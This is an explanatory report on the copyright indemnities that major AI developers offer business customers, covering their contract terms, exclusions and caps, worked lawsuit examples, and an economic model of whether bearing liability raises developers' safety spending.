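# AI developers' indemnities for users and the incentive to invest in safety

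## Indemnities, liability and what counts as safety spending

An indemnity is a contractual promise to pay another party's losses from a specified kind of claim. Since 2023, most large developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request) have given one to their paying business customers. It usually covers only lawsuits alleging that the model's output or training data infringes a copyright or other intellectual property right. No statute required these indemnities, so they are a chance to see what AI companies do after accepting liability voluntarily, and in particular whether they spend more on safety or mainly sell more software.

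### One lawsuit and who pays for it

Suppose an education company pays for an AI model and sells study guides that the model helped to write. A publisher finds passages from ten of its books in the guides and sues. It is not much of a defence that nobody at the company has ever opened the books. The publisher has to prove that someone copied the books and that the guides are "substantially similar" to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) explains that courts sometimes infer copying from access to the work, and that evidence that the model was trained on the work might show access. An article in the National Law Review argues that the end user might be liable for the copying, because the user's deliberate act produced the output.

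US law lets a copyright owner skip the proof of its actual losses and ask for a sum per work instead. Under *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*, the court ordinarily picks a figure between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and can go up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Ten books therefore cost between $7,500 and $300,000 in the ordinary case and at most $1.5 million. Suppose that the court settles on $20,000 a book and that the defence lawyers charge $300,000 (both figures are invented). The bill comes to $500,000. If the company pays its AI developer $5,000 a month, the contract between them splits the bill like this:

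| Contract | Customer pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $500,000 | $0 |
| Indemnity without a cap | $0 | $500,000 |
| Indemnity capped at 12 months' fees | $440,000 | $60,000 |
| Indemnity, but an exclusion applies | $500,000 | $0 |

The court awards the publisher the same $200,000 in every row. An indemnity also shifts only the costs that the customer would otherwise have paid. *German Publisher Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Copyright Infringement* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, reports that Penguin Random House sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in Munich over ChatGPT output resembling a German children's series. OpenAI would have had to answer that suit regardless of what it had promised its customers.

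Businesses that use AI output also face lawsuits. The film company Alcon alleges that Tesla and Elon Musk used a still from *Blade Runner 2049* to make an AI image for a promotional event. According to Law360's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc. et al* (2026), a judge refused to dismiss the copyright complaint in February 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026) reports that the court rejected Tesla and Musk's argument that feeding a picture into a generator to get a different picture is only "intermediate copying".

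### What an indemnity does and doesn't cover

Adobe's *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2023) describes indemnification as taking on the legal defence and paying the damages for certain types of claims. The first of these two promises, the duty to defend, means running the defence and paying for it. It matters even when the customer wins, because the lawyers in the example are still owed $300,000. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the two promises are commonly paired in the software industry because the vendor is usually responsible for the problem and best placed to fight the case.

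The customer gives up some control in return. Under OpenAI's *Business terms* (August 2023), the party providing the indemnity runs the defence and negotiates any settlement. It needs consent from the party it is indemnifying only if the settlement would make that party liable, impair its rights or admit fault on its behalf.

An exclusion removes certain claims or conduct from the indemnity. Adobe, for instance, excludes claims arising from the customer's edits to a generated image or from the context in which the customer uses it. A liability cap is the most a party must pay under the contract, often the fees for the past 12 months.

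A warranty, unlike an indemnity, is a promise about the product itself. OpenAI's August 2023 terms warranted that the service would match its documentation and disclaimed almost everything else, including the accuracy of the model's output. A customer can claim its own loss when the product fails to meet a warranty, whereas an indemnity of the kind in the table helps only when a third party sues. The Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that a California business owner sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that bad guidance from ChatGPT had led to defective confidentiality agreements. An output indemnity, which covers claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, would not help that owner, because the loss is the owner's own and no rights holder has sued.

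A developer's contract with its user gives nothing to bystanders, people the product harms who have no contract with either party. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America had to defend itself against two frivolous lawsuits from a person who relied on ChatGPT for legal advice and drafting. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) reports that Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026. Nippon was not a party to OpenAI's agreement with that user, so it has to rely on the general law of liability.

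That law has two main standards. Under negligence, whoever caused the harm pays only if they took less care than a reasonable person would. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were. Copyright infringement is subject to strict liability. Sprigman (2024) notes that a court can reduce the award to $200 a work when the infringement was innocent, which still leaves $2,000 to pay in the study-guide case. An indemnity resembles strict liability because, unless an exclusion applies, the developer owes the money whether or not it was careless.

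People expect liability to affect safety because whoever bears a loss has a reason to prevent it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) applies this idea in proposing that the model provider pay for infringement whenever the copied work appeared too often in its training data. The provider could then weigh the risk of copyright penalties against the effort of cleaning the data.

A developer with no liability for accidents may still invest in safety if its customers care enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider in this position. The losses fall on the firms that build on its model, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot, and those firms are willing to pay the provider for additional safety training. An indemnity could give the developer more reason to prevent the covered loss but leave the customer with less reason to do so.

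### Three things that go by the name of safety spending

"Safety" covers at least three quite different purchases, and a promise to pay for one kind of harm may do nothing for the others.

Legal-risk spending lowers the developer's chance of losing a lawsuit. It pays for training-data licences, filters that block near-copies, and lawyers. Much of it doesn't change how the model behaves. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case over the books used to train Anthropic's model Claude, the court held in 2025 that the training was fair use, which is lawful without permission. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the court also allowed Anthropic to buy print books and scan them, but not to download pirated copies and keep them in a central library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement that the court approved in July 2026. A developer that buys the same books avoids the piracy claim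 but ends up with essentially the same model, which gives the same medical advice and writes code with the same bugs.

Ordinary-harm spending lowers the rate of everyday accidents that harm users and other people, such as wrong advice, insecure code and abusive language. Most of the accidents that *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* considers are of this kind. For example, a developer might pay for better training data on medical questions or for testers who look for dangerous answers before release.

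Catastrophic-risk spending goes towards preventing rare events with enormous losses, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, or an AI system that its developer can no longer control. It pays for tests of dangerous capabilities, security against model theft and research on keeping models under human oversight. Developers sometimes also delay a release for the same purpose. A copyright indemnity doesn't cover losses from these catastrophes.

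Spending on legal risk and spending on safety overlap a little. Smith and Nowbar (2023), in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, say the company's copyright filters build on its wider work on digital safety and security, which includes classifiers, content filtering and abuse monitoring. A team that builds monitoring to catch copied text could plausibly reuse some of it to catch requests for malware, but this would have to be shown case by case. A filter that compares a model's code with public code has no obvious second use, and a rise in legal-risk spending is weak evidence of a rise in safety spending.

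### From disclaimers to promises in 2023

At the start of 2023, users bore the risk instead. That March, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) provided the service "as is", with no warranty against infringement, and capped liability at the greater of 12 months' fees or $100. The user had to indemnify OpenAI for claims over the user's "Content", which the terms defined to include the model's output. If the publisher in the example had also sued OpenAI, the education company would have owed OpenAI's legal bill as well as its own. These terms departed from normal software practice, and Wilson Sonsini attributes developers' reluctance to indemnify users partly to training data, because developers had scraped much of it from the web and content owners were already suing.

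One early exception came in June 2022, when GitHub, which Microsoft owns, agreed to cover some infringement claims over code from its assistant Copilot if the customer switched on a filter for code matching public repositories, according to the law firm Proskauer (2023). Adobe (2023) announced an enterprise version of its image generator Firefly on 8 June 2023. Creative Bloq (2023) reported that an Adobe executive said it would include full indemnification as "a proof point" of its commercial safety. Adobe could say this comfortably because it had trained the first Firefly model on its own stock images, openly licensed content and works whose copyright had expired. The image library Shutterstock followed with its own indemnity in July.

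These were narrow tools, but on 7 September Microsoft made a broader promise covering its Copilot assistants generally, including the ones in Word and Excel. It would defend paying commercial customers and pay any judgment or settlement, so long as they used the built-in filters and did not try to generate infringing material. IBM (2023) confirmed protections for its own watsonx models on 28 September, and IBM's *Generative AI that's tailored for your business needs with watsonx.ai* adds that the indemnity has no cap and that customers need not indemnify IBM in return. Google followed on 12 October with one indemnity for training data and another for output, set out in *Shared fate* (Suggs and Venables, 2023). Suggs and Venables conceded that the training-data indemnity was an existing protection, which Google was now spelling out because customers had asked.

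OpenAI's reversal is the easiest to follow, because the company keeps its old terms online. On 28 August it offered to cover business customers against claims that its services infringed, but excluded output, for which the customer still had to indemnify OpenAI. The 12-month cap also applied to the indemnity. On 6 November, OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) introduced "Copyright Shield", a promise to defend customers and pay their costs. The 14 November version of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) dropped the exclusion for output but kept one for the customer's own input, extended the promise to OpenAI's training data, and exempted indemnities from the cap.

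The change took eleven weeks. In that time Microsoft, IBM and Google had all offered indemnities. The November announcement mentioned built-in copyright safeguards but described no new ones. Competition therefore seems a more likely cause of the change than engineering, though timing alone can't settle the question.

Anthropic was the last to announce an indemnity, on 19 December 2023, and its terms took effect for direct customers on 1 January 2024. It promised to defend customers and to pay approved settlements and judgments (Anthropic, 2023). By then, according to Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, such protection had become standard for certain paying customers, though generally not for users of free versions. But *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of terms of service, found that the makers of the coding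 tools Replit and Cursor still require users to indemnify them.

### Incentive or marketing

Does a voluntary indemnity make a developer spend more on safety, and if so, on which kind? One answer is that it gives the developer an incentive to prevent problems, because the developer now pays when things go wrong. Smith and Nowbar use the word "incentive", but they apply it to the condition that customers keep the filters on, which affects customers' behaviour at least as much as Microsoft's.

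*Dream machine* (2026), a work on the creative economy, makes a related argument, calling an indemnity a "receipt" for the work of getting consent for training data. Two of its examples, IBM and Google, fit badly. IBM published its training sources, and the first on the list is Common Crawl, a bulk scrape of the public web. Suggs and Venables, writing for Google, promise cover "regardless of the training data". A developer can evidently offer an indemnity without having asked everyone's permission.

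A competing explanation is that indemnities are marketing. RightsTech's *When It Comes to AI-Powered Creation Tools, 'Safe' Is The New Black* (2023) called them "a key selling point" for companies that had spent millions on AI features and needed customers to accept higher prices. *Exploring AI indemnities*, by the law firm Farrer & Co, asks whether providers act out of benevolence or self-interest, and the first reason it gives is that they want users to feel confident.

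Akber Datoo, a member of the UK Law Society's technology committee, told The Daily Upside's *Big Tech's Legal Shield Promises Are All About Keeping Customers In-House* that intellectual property was the biggest legal worry for companies considering generative AI, but that there had been little direct action against users so far. If he was right, indemnities were worth a lot to customers and cost developers very little. Exclusions could reduce that cost further. Runtime's *AI vendors promised indemnification against copyright lawsuits. The details are messy* found the contracts full of loopholes and ambiguous language.

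Both answers can be partly true, since a company might make the promise to win customers and then discover that it has a reason to reduce claims. The disagreement is about whether the expected payouts are large enough to change what a developer does. Copyright indemnities can directly test this only for spending on legal risk. Carmakers' pledges to pay for crashes of their self-driving systems are a harder test, because the losses include injuries, which a company cannot prevent by buying a licence.

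## What the contracts of AI developers cover and exclude

Whether payouts are large enough to change a developer's behaviour depends first on which claims the developer has agreed to pay. The current promises are in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and the service terms of Google Cloud, which sells Google's models to companies. Microsoft (2023) announced what it would and wouldn't cover, and its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the safeguards that some customers must install to keep the cover.

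The May 2025 version of a separate contract, the OpenAI Services Agreement, sets out OpenAI's cap and its procedure for claims. A newer version took effect in January 2026. It keeps a cap of 12 months' fees and an indemnity for intellectual property claims, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Google likewise sets out its cap and the rules for conducting the defence in its main agreement. The version that the reseller Carahsoft publishes for US government customers gives Google a right to step in and defend them.

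| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has cover | Customers of the API and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Business customers, for paid use | Paying commercial customers | Paying customers of listed services |
| Which claims | The service or its output infringes intellectual property | Paid use, training data or output infringes intellectual property | Output infringes copyright, patents, trademarks, trade secrets or publicity rights | Training data or output infringes intellectual property |
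| Main exclusions | Edited or combined output; infringement the customer should have foreseen; trademarks used in trade | The same, where they gave rise to the claim; patented inventions in output; the customer's own breach | The customer's inputs and edits; infringement it should have foreseen; trademarks used in trade | Edited output; infringement it should have foreseen; use after a complaint; trademarks used in trade |
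| Cap on the indemnity | None | None | None stated | Set in the main agreement |
| Who runs the defence | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google may step in (US government version) |
| What the customer must do | Use filters and citations, report claims promptly, cooperate | Report claims promptly, cooperate | Use filters; some must also test for copying | Use filters and citations |

The API is the interface through which another company's software calls the model. Publicity rights let people object to the commercial use of their name, face or voice.

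### Who is left out

An ordinary personal subscription comes with no indemnity. Anthropic sells its consumer products under different terms, and Microsoft excludes free and consumer products, even those with "Copilot" in the name. A small business that signs up as a consumer may be worse off still, because OpenAI's general Terms of Use, as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), require business users to indemnify OpenAI for third-party claims over their use of the service.

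OpenAI's cover varies even among its business plans. OpenAI gives the output indemnity to API customers and to "Enterprise" customers, and it defines "Enterprise" as ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. That definition omits ChatGPT Business, whose customers appear to have only the base indemnity in the Services Agreement. The base indemnity covers claims that OpenAI's service infringes but excludes claims arising from the customer's inputs or outputs.

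The indemnity also doesn't extend to the customer's own customers. Suppose a software firm builds a contract-drafting tool on Claude and sells it to law offices. Anthropic will defend the firm and its staff, but a law office sued over a clause the tool wrote has no claim on Anthropic and needs a separate indemnity from the software firm.

Customers can also lose the indemnity by using another company's model. Google offers more than 200 models through its cloud, but its list of indemnified services includes five model families, all Google's own. Google disclaims liability for models that come with separate terms, such as an open-source licence. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps a similar list. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that on 20 August 2026 AWS added three services to it, two of which are agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks for the customer.

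OpenAI offers beta services "as-is" for testing and excludes them from every indemnity. Google does the same with previews and limits its total liability for them to $25,000, or less if the main agreement sets a lower figure. OpenAI acknowledges in its May 2025 agreement that beta services haven't gone through the same security measures and auditing as its other services. The indemnities therefore don't cover the products where mistakes are most likely, and a developer that worries about claims can keep a feature in beta for longer instead of fixing it.

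OpenAI also excludes one feature by name: it won't indemnify anyone for Prompt-to-Voice, which generates a synthetic voice from a written description, or for the feature's output. The obvious danger is that a voice will resemble a real person's. OpenAI leaves that risk to its customers, who must get consent before reproducing anyone's voice and disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Microsoft, by contrast, included publicity rights in its 2023 promise for Copilot. OpenAI's exclusion looks much like an insurer's refusal to cover a bad risk, though the company gives no reason for it.

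### OpenAI's six exclusions

A customer with the right plan and a finished product can still lose the output indemnity. OpenAI won't pay where:

1. the customer or its end users knew, or should have known, that the output infringed or was likely to;
2. they disabled, ignored or didn't use a relevant citation, filter or safety feature;
3. someone modified or transformed the output, or used it in combination with products or services that OpenAI didn't supply;
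4. they had no right to use the input, or the files for fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data), that produced the output;
5. the claim is about trademarks and the customer used the output in trade or commerce;
6. the output came from a third party's content or app.

The third exclusion is potentially very broad. The education company's editors will have corrected the text of its study guides, and its designers will have laid it out using other software. On a literal reading, the company has modified the output and combined it with someone else's product, so OpenAI owes nothing.

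Anthropic's wording is more favorable to the customer. It also excludes modifications and combinations, but only "to the extent" that the claim arises from them. If an editor moved some commas in a passage that the model had copied, the publisher's claim would still arise from the copying, and Anthropic would have to pay. OpenAI uses the same "to the extent" wording in its base indemnity but not in its output indemnity, which "does not apply where" one of the six conditions holds. A customer's lawyer would presumably argue that OpenAI can't have meant to exclude trivial edits, but in the earlier example that argument would decide who pays the $500,000 bill.

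The first exclusion also counts the knowledge of end users, which the May 2025 agreement defines to include anyone who uses the customer's application. If the education company puts a chatbot on its website and a student asks for a chapter of a textbook word for word, the student arguably should have known that the answer would infringe. The company could then lose its cover even if it didn't know about the request.

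Google's indemnity depends on whether the customer itself knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Unlike OpenAI's, it also excludes output that the customer uses after the rights holder has complained. This exclusion gives the customer a reason to withdraw the material quickly and limits how much a single copied passage can cost Google.

Under an unusual exclusion in Anthropic's contract, neither side has to indemnify the other for allegations arising from the other's "violations of law". Copyright infringement is a violation of law, so a hostile reader could argue that the phrase cancels the whole indemnity. An arbitrator would probably reject that reading, because it would leave Anthropic with almost nothing to indemnify.

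ConductAtlas quotes a narrower exclusion from AWS, which does not cover claims over output when the customer's own inputs infringe someone's rights. Every developer in the table has a version of this exclusion. It is the easiest to justify, since the developer can't check who owns each document a customer uploads.

### The cap and the customer's own indemnity

For most failures, clause L.3 limits Anthropic's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and rules out compensation for lost profits or lost data. Suppose Anthropic breaks its promise of confidentiality by leaking the education company's unpublished guides. If putting this right costs $200,000, the education company can recover at most the $60,000 it paid in fees that year.

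The same clause exempts indemnities from the limit. If the publisher's lawsuit costs $500,000 and no exclusion applies, Anthropic owes all of it, which is more than eight years of the customer's fees. OpenAI's output indemnity remained uncapped in the May 2025 agreement. The lack of a cap makes the indemnities interesting as an incentive, because almost everywhere else in these contracts a customer can't recover more than it paid in a year.

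But the exemption also applies to the customer's promises, so the amount the customer may owe has no limit either. Under clause K.2, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay the judgment when a third party's claim relates to the customer's inputs, or to a use that Anthropic's usage policy or other restrictions prohibit. If the education company pastes in a rival's textbook and asks for a rewritten version, and the rival sues Anthropic, the company has to pay for Anthropic's defence. It would also have trouble getting Anthropic's help with its own defence, because Anthropic's indemnity excludes claims arising from inputs.

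OpenAI requires more of its customers under its May 2025 agreement. The customer indemnifies OpenAI for claims related to the customer's applications or to "Customer Content", which the agreement defines as both input and output. OpenAI's own indemnity for output takes priority where the two conflict, so OpenAI still pays for covered intellectual property claims. The customer must cover any other kind of claim over the model's output, even when the customer did nothing wrong.

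OpenAI also has less freedom than Anthropic to weaken its promises. Its May 2025 agreement bars it from materially reducing the output indemnity without the customer's written consent, whereas Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. If OpenAI believes that a service is likely to attract an infringement claim, it can limit its losses by buying the necessary rights, or by replacing or modifying the service. If none of these is commercially practicable, it can end the contract and refund whatever the customer prepaid.

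A company may withdraw an indemnity, as AWS has shown. According to The Biggish's *AWS drops patent indemnification for media codecs, pushes liability to customers*, AWS told customers in February 2026 that it would stop indemnifying them against patent claims over codecs, the methods that compress audio and video, in six of its media services. Patent holders had asked for licence fees that AWS considered unreasonable, and negotiations had failed. AWS could have prevented the claims by paying for licences, but it moved the risk to its customers instead. The case isn't about AI, but it shows a weakness of voluntary liability as an incentive, since a company can respond to a rising cost by cancelling the promise.

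### Microsoft's required mitigations

Microsoft is the most specific about what customers must do. People who use its ready-made Copilots have little to configure, because Microsoft has fixed the safety systems in place. Businesses that build products on the Azure OpenAI Service, which provides OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, must meet a list of conditions. Some of these also apply to other Microsoft services with adjustable safety systems, and GitHub has a separate rule.

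| Product and use | What the customer must have in place | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI and other adjustable services | A standing instruction that tells the model to avoid copyright infringement | December 2023 |
| Azure OpenAI and other adjustable services | Tests for copied third-party content, action against significant ongoing copying, and a report of the results | December 2023 |
| Azure OpenAI, writing code | A filter that blocks or labels protected code, and a filter that blocks jailbreaks | December 2023 |
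| Azure OpenAI, writing text | A filter that blocks protected text, and a filter that blocks jailbreaks | December 2023 |
| GitHub | A filter that blocks code matching public code, or compliance with the licences it cites | November 2023 |

Microsoft requires a customer whose code filter only labels protected code to comply with any licence that the filter cites for the code in dispute. Since May 2024, Microsoft has also limited its cover for customers who let the filter run after the user has received the output. It won't cover text that the filter flags late, and it covers late-flagged code only if the customer follows the cited licence. For images, Microsoft requires only the standing instruction and the tests.

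When Microsoft adds a condition for an existing product, customers have six months to comply. A customer that asks Microsoft to take over a lawsuit must show that it met every relevant condition and hand over the test report. A company that did the tests but lost the report could be refused the indemnity.

Customers must therefore do much of the work of preventing infringement, whatever Microsoft does with its own models. Nearly all of this work is spending to reduce legal risk, except the jailbreak filter, which can also stop harmful requests. How the indemnity's conditions affect customers' behaviour is a separate question.

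### Four claims against one customer

A payroll software company might pay an AI developer $5,000 a month for a model that it uses to write code, answer questions from the public and pay its suppliers.

If the model reproduces a function from an open-source library and the company ships it without following the licence, the library's owner may sue for copyright infringement. Output indemnities are meant to cover such claims. Anthropic pays under clause K.1, even though the company has built the function into a larger program, because the function would infringe by itself and the claim therefore doesn't arise from the combination. Google pays under clause 20(i) if nobody edited the code and the company left the filters on. Microsoft pays under its copyright commitment if the company met the conditions for code.

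OpenAI makes the company a promise in clause 1(a), but the third exclusion is a serious problem because programmers hardly ever ship a model's output unedited and on its own. OpenAI also warns in clause 4 that generated code may be subject to third-party licences. If the company saw a citation to the library and ignored it, the second exclusion applies as well. A patent claim over the same function would turn out differently, because Anthropic excludes patented inventions in output, while Microsoft specifically included patents.

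Now suppose that the company's chatbot falsely tells a visitor that a named accountant has been convicted of fraud, and the accountant sues the company for defamation. The company has to pay, because Microsoft's indemnity expressly excludes defamation and the other three cover only intellectual property. Suing the developer for supplying a bad answer wouldn't help the company much either, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, disclaims any warranty that output is accurate.

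The accountant might also sue the developer. If the developer were OpenAI, the company would owe it an indemnity under clause 13.2 of the May 2025 agreement, because the answer is Customer Content and the chatbot is a customer application. Anthropic would pay for its own defence unless the claim related to the company's inputs or to a prohibited use. Neither developer would pay for the company's lawyers, but the company's choice of developer could determine whether it also has to pay for the developer's.

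The third claim arises from an agent's mistake. The company tells the agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $4,000, and it sends $40,000. Clause 14 of OpenAI's service terms covers "dots", OpenAI's agents, and related features. It makes users responsible for the actions that agents take on their behalf, including transactions. Users must also give clear instructions, set limits, monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas dates these responsibilities to an update on 30 September 2026. Under these terms, the company bears the $36,000 loss unless the supplier or the bank returns the money.

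Google likewise makes customers solely responsible for what their agents do, and states that an agent's actions "are not Generated Output" (clause 20(n)). Its output indemnity applies only to Generated Output. If an agent uploaded a pirated film to the customer's website and the studio sued, Google could argue that the upload was an action and that it owed nothing. ConductAtlas also recorded a change in October 2026 that extended Google's use restrictions, and an indemnification clause, to AI agents. Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for all activity under its account (clause D.5), and Microsoft's promise is limited to intellectual property.

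An output indemnity couldn't have covered the overpayment, because no third party is suing. The company would need a guarantee that the agent works, which the developers' standard terms don't offer. OpenAI comes closest, because its May 2025 agreement keeps a warranty that the service will match its documentation. Even if the company could prove a breach, it would have to show that the loss was direct, and the cap would limit its recovery to $60,000.

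In the last claim, the company owns a warehouse, and the model writes a maintenance guide for the conveyor belt that leaves out the step of cutting the power. A visiting electrician follows the guide and loses two fingers. If the electrician sues the company, the company or its insurer pays, because none of the four indemnities covers bodily injury.

If the electrician sues the developer directly, the general law of liability applies, as it does to Nippon's suit against OpenAI. But the developer may be able to demand reimbursement from the company. OpenAI could do so under clause 13.2, because the guide was output. Anthropic could do so under K.2 if the claim related to the company's inputs or the use was prohibited. Developers prohibit some dangerous uses. Google, for instance, bars customers from using its generative services for clinical purposes, and OpenAI states that its services aren't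 intended for diagnosis or treatment.

A developer that might owe an injured bystander $2 million has less reason to prevent the injury if a customer has promised to reimburse it, which counts against the idea that the contracts make developers take more care. How much less depends on whether the customer has the money. A bank probably has $2 million, but a payroll company may not, and the developer would then bear most of the loss despite the contract.

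### How common these terms are

The large developers are unusual in offering an intellectual property indemnity at all. State of AI, a reference site, reports figures from March 2025 by TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, and CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics:

| Term in AI vendors' contracts | Share of vendors or contracts |
|---|---|
| Indemnity for intellectual property claims | 33% |
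| Cap on the vendor's own liability | 88% |
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% |
| Broad rights for the vendor to use data | 92% |

Two-thirds of vendors therefore offered no intellectual property indemnity more than a year after the large developers had all announced theirs. This is probably because "AI vendors" includes many smaller companies, which can't easily absorb a $500,000 lawsuit and often don't control how the models they sell were trained. In its terms, the automation company IPsoft, for example, excludes claims that output infringes intellectual property and declines to promise that output contains no third-party material.

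A customer's promise to indemnify the vendor seems to be more common. ConductAtlas' *Customer indemnifies AWS for third-party claims from use* finds such a clause on 224 of the 343 platforms it tracks, or 65%. Those platforms aren't all AI vendors, so the figure isn't directly comparable with TermScout's 33%. Still, a business that buys an AI product from a company other than the few large developers should probably expect to give an indemnity rather than receive one.

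## How bearing the loss changes a developer's safety spending

Economists have a standard model of whether paying for accidents makes a company more careful. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) begins with accidents that only one side can prevent, such as a burst water main that floods someone's basement. Customers can prevent some AI accidents, such as by checking what the model wrote, but the basic argument is easier to follow if we leave out their precautions.

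Shavell assumes that society wants to minimise the total cost of safety and accidents, x + H(x), where x is the developer's safety spending and H(x) is the expected harm at that level of spending (the probability of an accident times the loss it causes). The developer considers only its own costs, so if it pays only a fraction s of the harm, its loss share, it minimises x + s·H(x).

Suppose a developer can spend nothing, $2 million or $5 million a year on safety, leaving expected harm of $20 million, $10 million or $6 million respectively. The table shows the totals in millions of dollars.

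| Safety spending | Expected harm | Society's total | Developer's total, s = 0.1 | Developer's total, s = 0.5 | Developer's total, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | **2** | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 3 | **7** | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | **11** | 5.6 | 8 | **9.8** |

Society does best when the developer spends $5 million on safety. People still suffer $6 million of harm at that level, but preventing another $1 million of it isn't worthwhile if doing so would cost, say, $3 million.

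The developer compares the cost of each increase in safety spending with its own saving, which is its share s of the harm prevented. Raising spending from nothing to $2 million prevents $10 million of harm, so it pays only if s is above 0.2. Raising it from $2 million to $5 million costs another $3 million and prevents another $4 million of harm, so it pays only if s is above 0.75. If s is between 0.2 and 0.75, the developer spends $2 million.

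An indemnity increases safety spending only if it raises s, the developer's share of the loss, past a threshold. Raising s from 0.15 to 0.25 would halve the expected harm. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.7 would cost the developer an extra $4.5 million a year in claims without reducing the harm further.

The jumps are this large because the developer has only three options. If it could adjust its spending a dollar at a time, almost any increase in s would raise spending a little. Real decisions are probably a mixture of gradual choices, such as how many testers to hire, and all-or-nothing ones, such as whether to delay a release.

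### What determines the loss share

The developer's loss share, s, depends heavily on the contract terms. The lawsuit over the study guides cost $500,000. If the publisher sues only the customer, an indemnity capped at $60,000 makes s 0.12, and a developer with the costs in the table would spend nothing on safety. Without the cap, s is 1. On this model, OpenAI's decision to exempt its indemnities from the cap mattered at least as much as its decision to cover output. If exclusions defeat half of all claims by value, s falls to 0.5.

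Many victims also never sue. If only one rights holder in ten discovers the copying, the developer pays for a tenth of the harm even under a perfect indemnity. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) corrects for this by setting damages at 1/q times the harm, where q is the probability that the injurer has to pay. US courts can award copyright owners far more than they lost, which may make up for some of the undetected copying.

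An indemnity has an advantage over negligence law, because the customer doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts find it hard to judge whether a company should have done more safety research. Shavell points out that a company may avoid investigating a danger, because the investigation could become evidence that it had a chance to fix the problem. A developer that has to pay whether or not it was careless has less reason to avoid investigating. This changes little for copyright, since infringement is already subject to strict liability, but it would matter for an indemnity that covered bad advice or faulty code.

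The developer's size also affects its safety spending, because much safety work costs the same however many customers a model has. If the number of customers in the example doubles, expected harm rises to $40 million, $20 million or $12 million, and the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.375. A large developer may therefore do safety work at a loss share that would lead a small one to do none.

But full liability doesn't guarantee the right amount of safety research. In *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, Daughety and Reinganum (2010) treat this research as a fixed cost of this kind, as it is for new drugs and aircraft. They find that a monopolist liable for all the harm still spends too little. When several firms sell close substitutes, they can spend too much, because each uses safety to take customers from the others.

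### Users who already know the risk

Customers will pay less for a product they expect to lose money on, so a developer has some reason to prevent even the harm it doesn't pay for. The analysis so far has assumed that the developer ignores such harm.

Suppose developers don't indemnify their customers, running the model costs $30 million a year, and customers know exactly how risky it is. A developer that spends nothing on safety can charge as little as $30 million, but its customers also expect $20 million of losses, so the product costs them $50 million in total. A developer that spends $5 million on safety has to charge at least $35 million, but its customers expect only $6 million of losses, for a total of $41 million. Customers choose the safer product despite its higher price, and the careless developer goes out of business.

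If the careful developer adds a full indemnity, its price rises to $41 million and its customers' expected losses fall to zero. The customers' total expected cost stays the same, and the developer still spends $5 million on safety. When users judge the risk correctly, the price already gives the developer an incentive to invest in safety, and the indemnity adds none.

Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, gives the general rule that when buyers are informed, a seller spends on safety until the last dollar cuts the buyers' expected losses by a dollar. He credits the economist Michael Spence (1977) with the version for badly informed buyers, in which the seller stops when the last dollar cuts the buyers' own *estimate* of their losses by a dollar. If buyers underestimate the benefit of extra safety, they get too little of it.

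This can go into the formula. Let m be the fraction of any reduction in their own losses that users notice and will pay for. The developer then minimises

x + [s + m(1 − s)]·H(x).

The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.75 now apply to the term in square brackets rather than to s alone. Without an indemnity, s is 0 and the term equals m. If users notice a tenth of the benefit, the term is 0.1 and the developer spends nothing. An indemnity that raises s to 0.5 lifts the term to 0.55, and the developer spends $2 million. If users notice 80% of the benefit, the same indemnity raises the term from 0.8 to 0.9, but spending stays at $5 million.

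When users overestimate the benefit, m is above 1, and an indemnity weakens the developer's incentive to invest in safety. Without an indemnity, nervous customers would pay for more safety than the risk justifies. The indemnity reassures them, so they are less willing to pay for the extra safety.

The formula also assumes that users bear any loss the developer doesn't. Harm to bystanders affects what users will pay for a model only if the bystanders can recover their losses from the user. A publisher can do that, as can the electrician who followed the faulty maintenance guide, but the victim of a criminal who used a model to write malware usually can't. The criminal also won't pay more for a model that refuses to write malware.

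### Which risks users underrate

Business customers should be better than consumers at judging risk. Shavell expects them to know the risks fairly accurately because they buy often and in large quantities, and make calculated decisions. But few businesses have used AI models for long, and the products change every few months.

Psychologists' findings don't settle whether people generally overestimate or underestimate the risks of products. Geistfeld describes two legal scholars who draw opposite conclusions from them, though both agree that people overestimate a danger once somebody draws their attention to it. Geistfeld sides with the scholar who thinks people usually underestimate the risks, because most users of most products never have an accident and infer that there is nothing to worry about.

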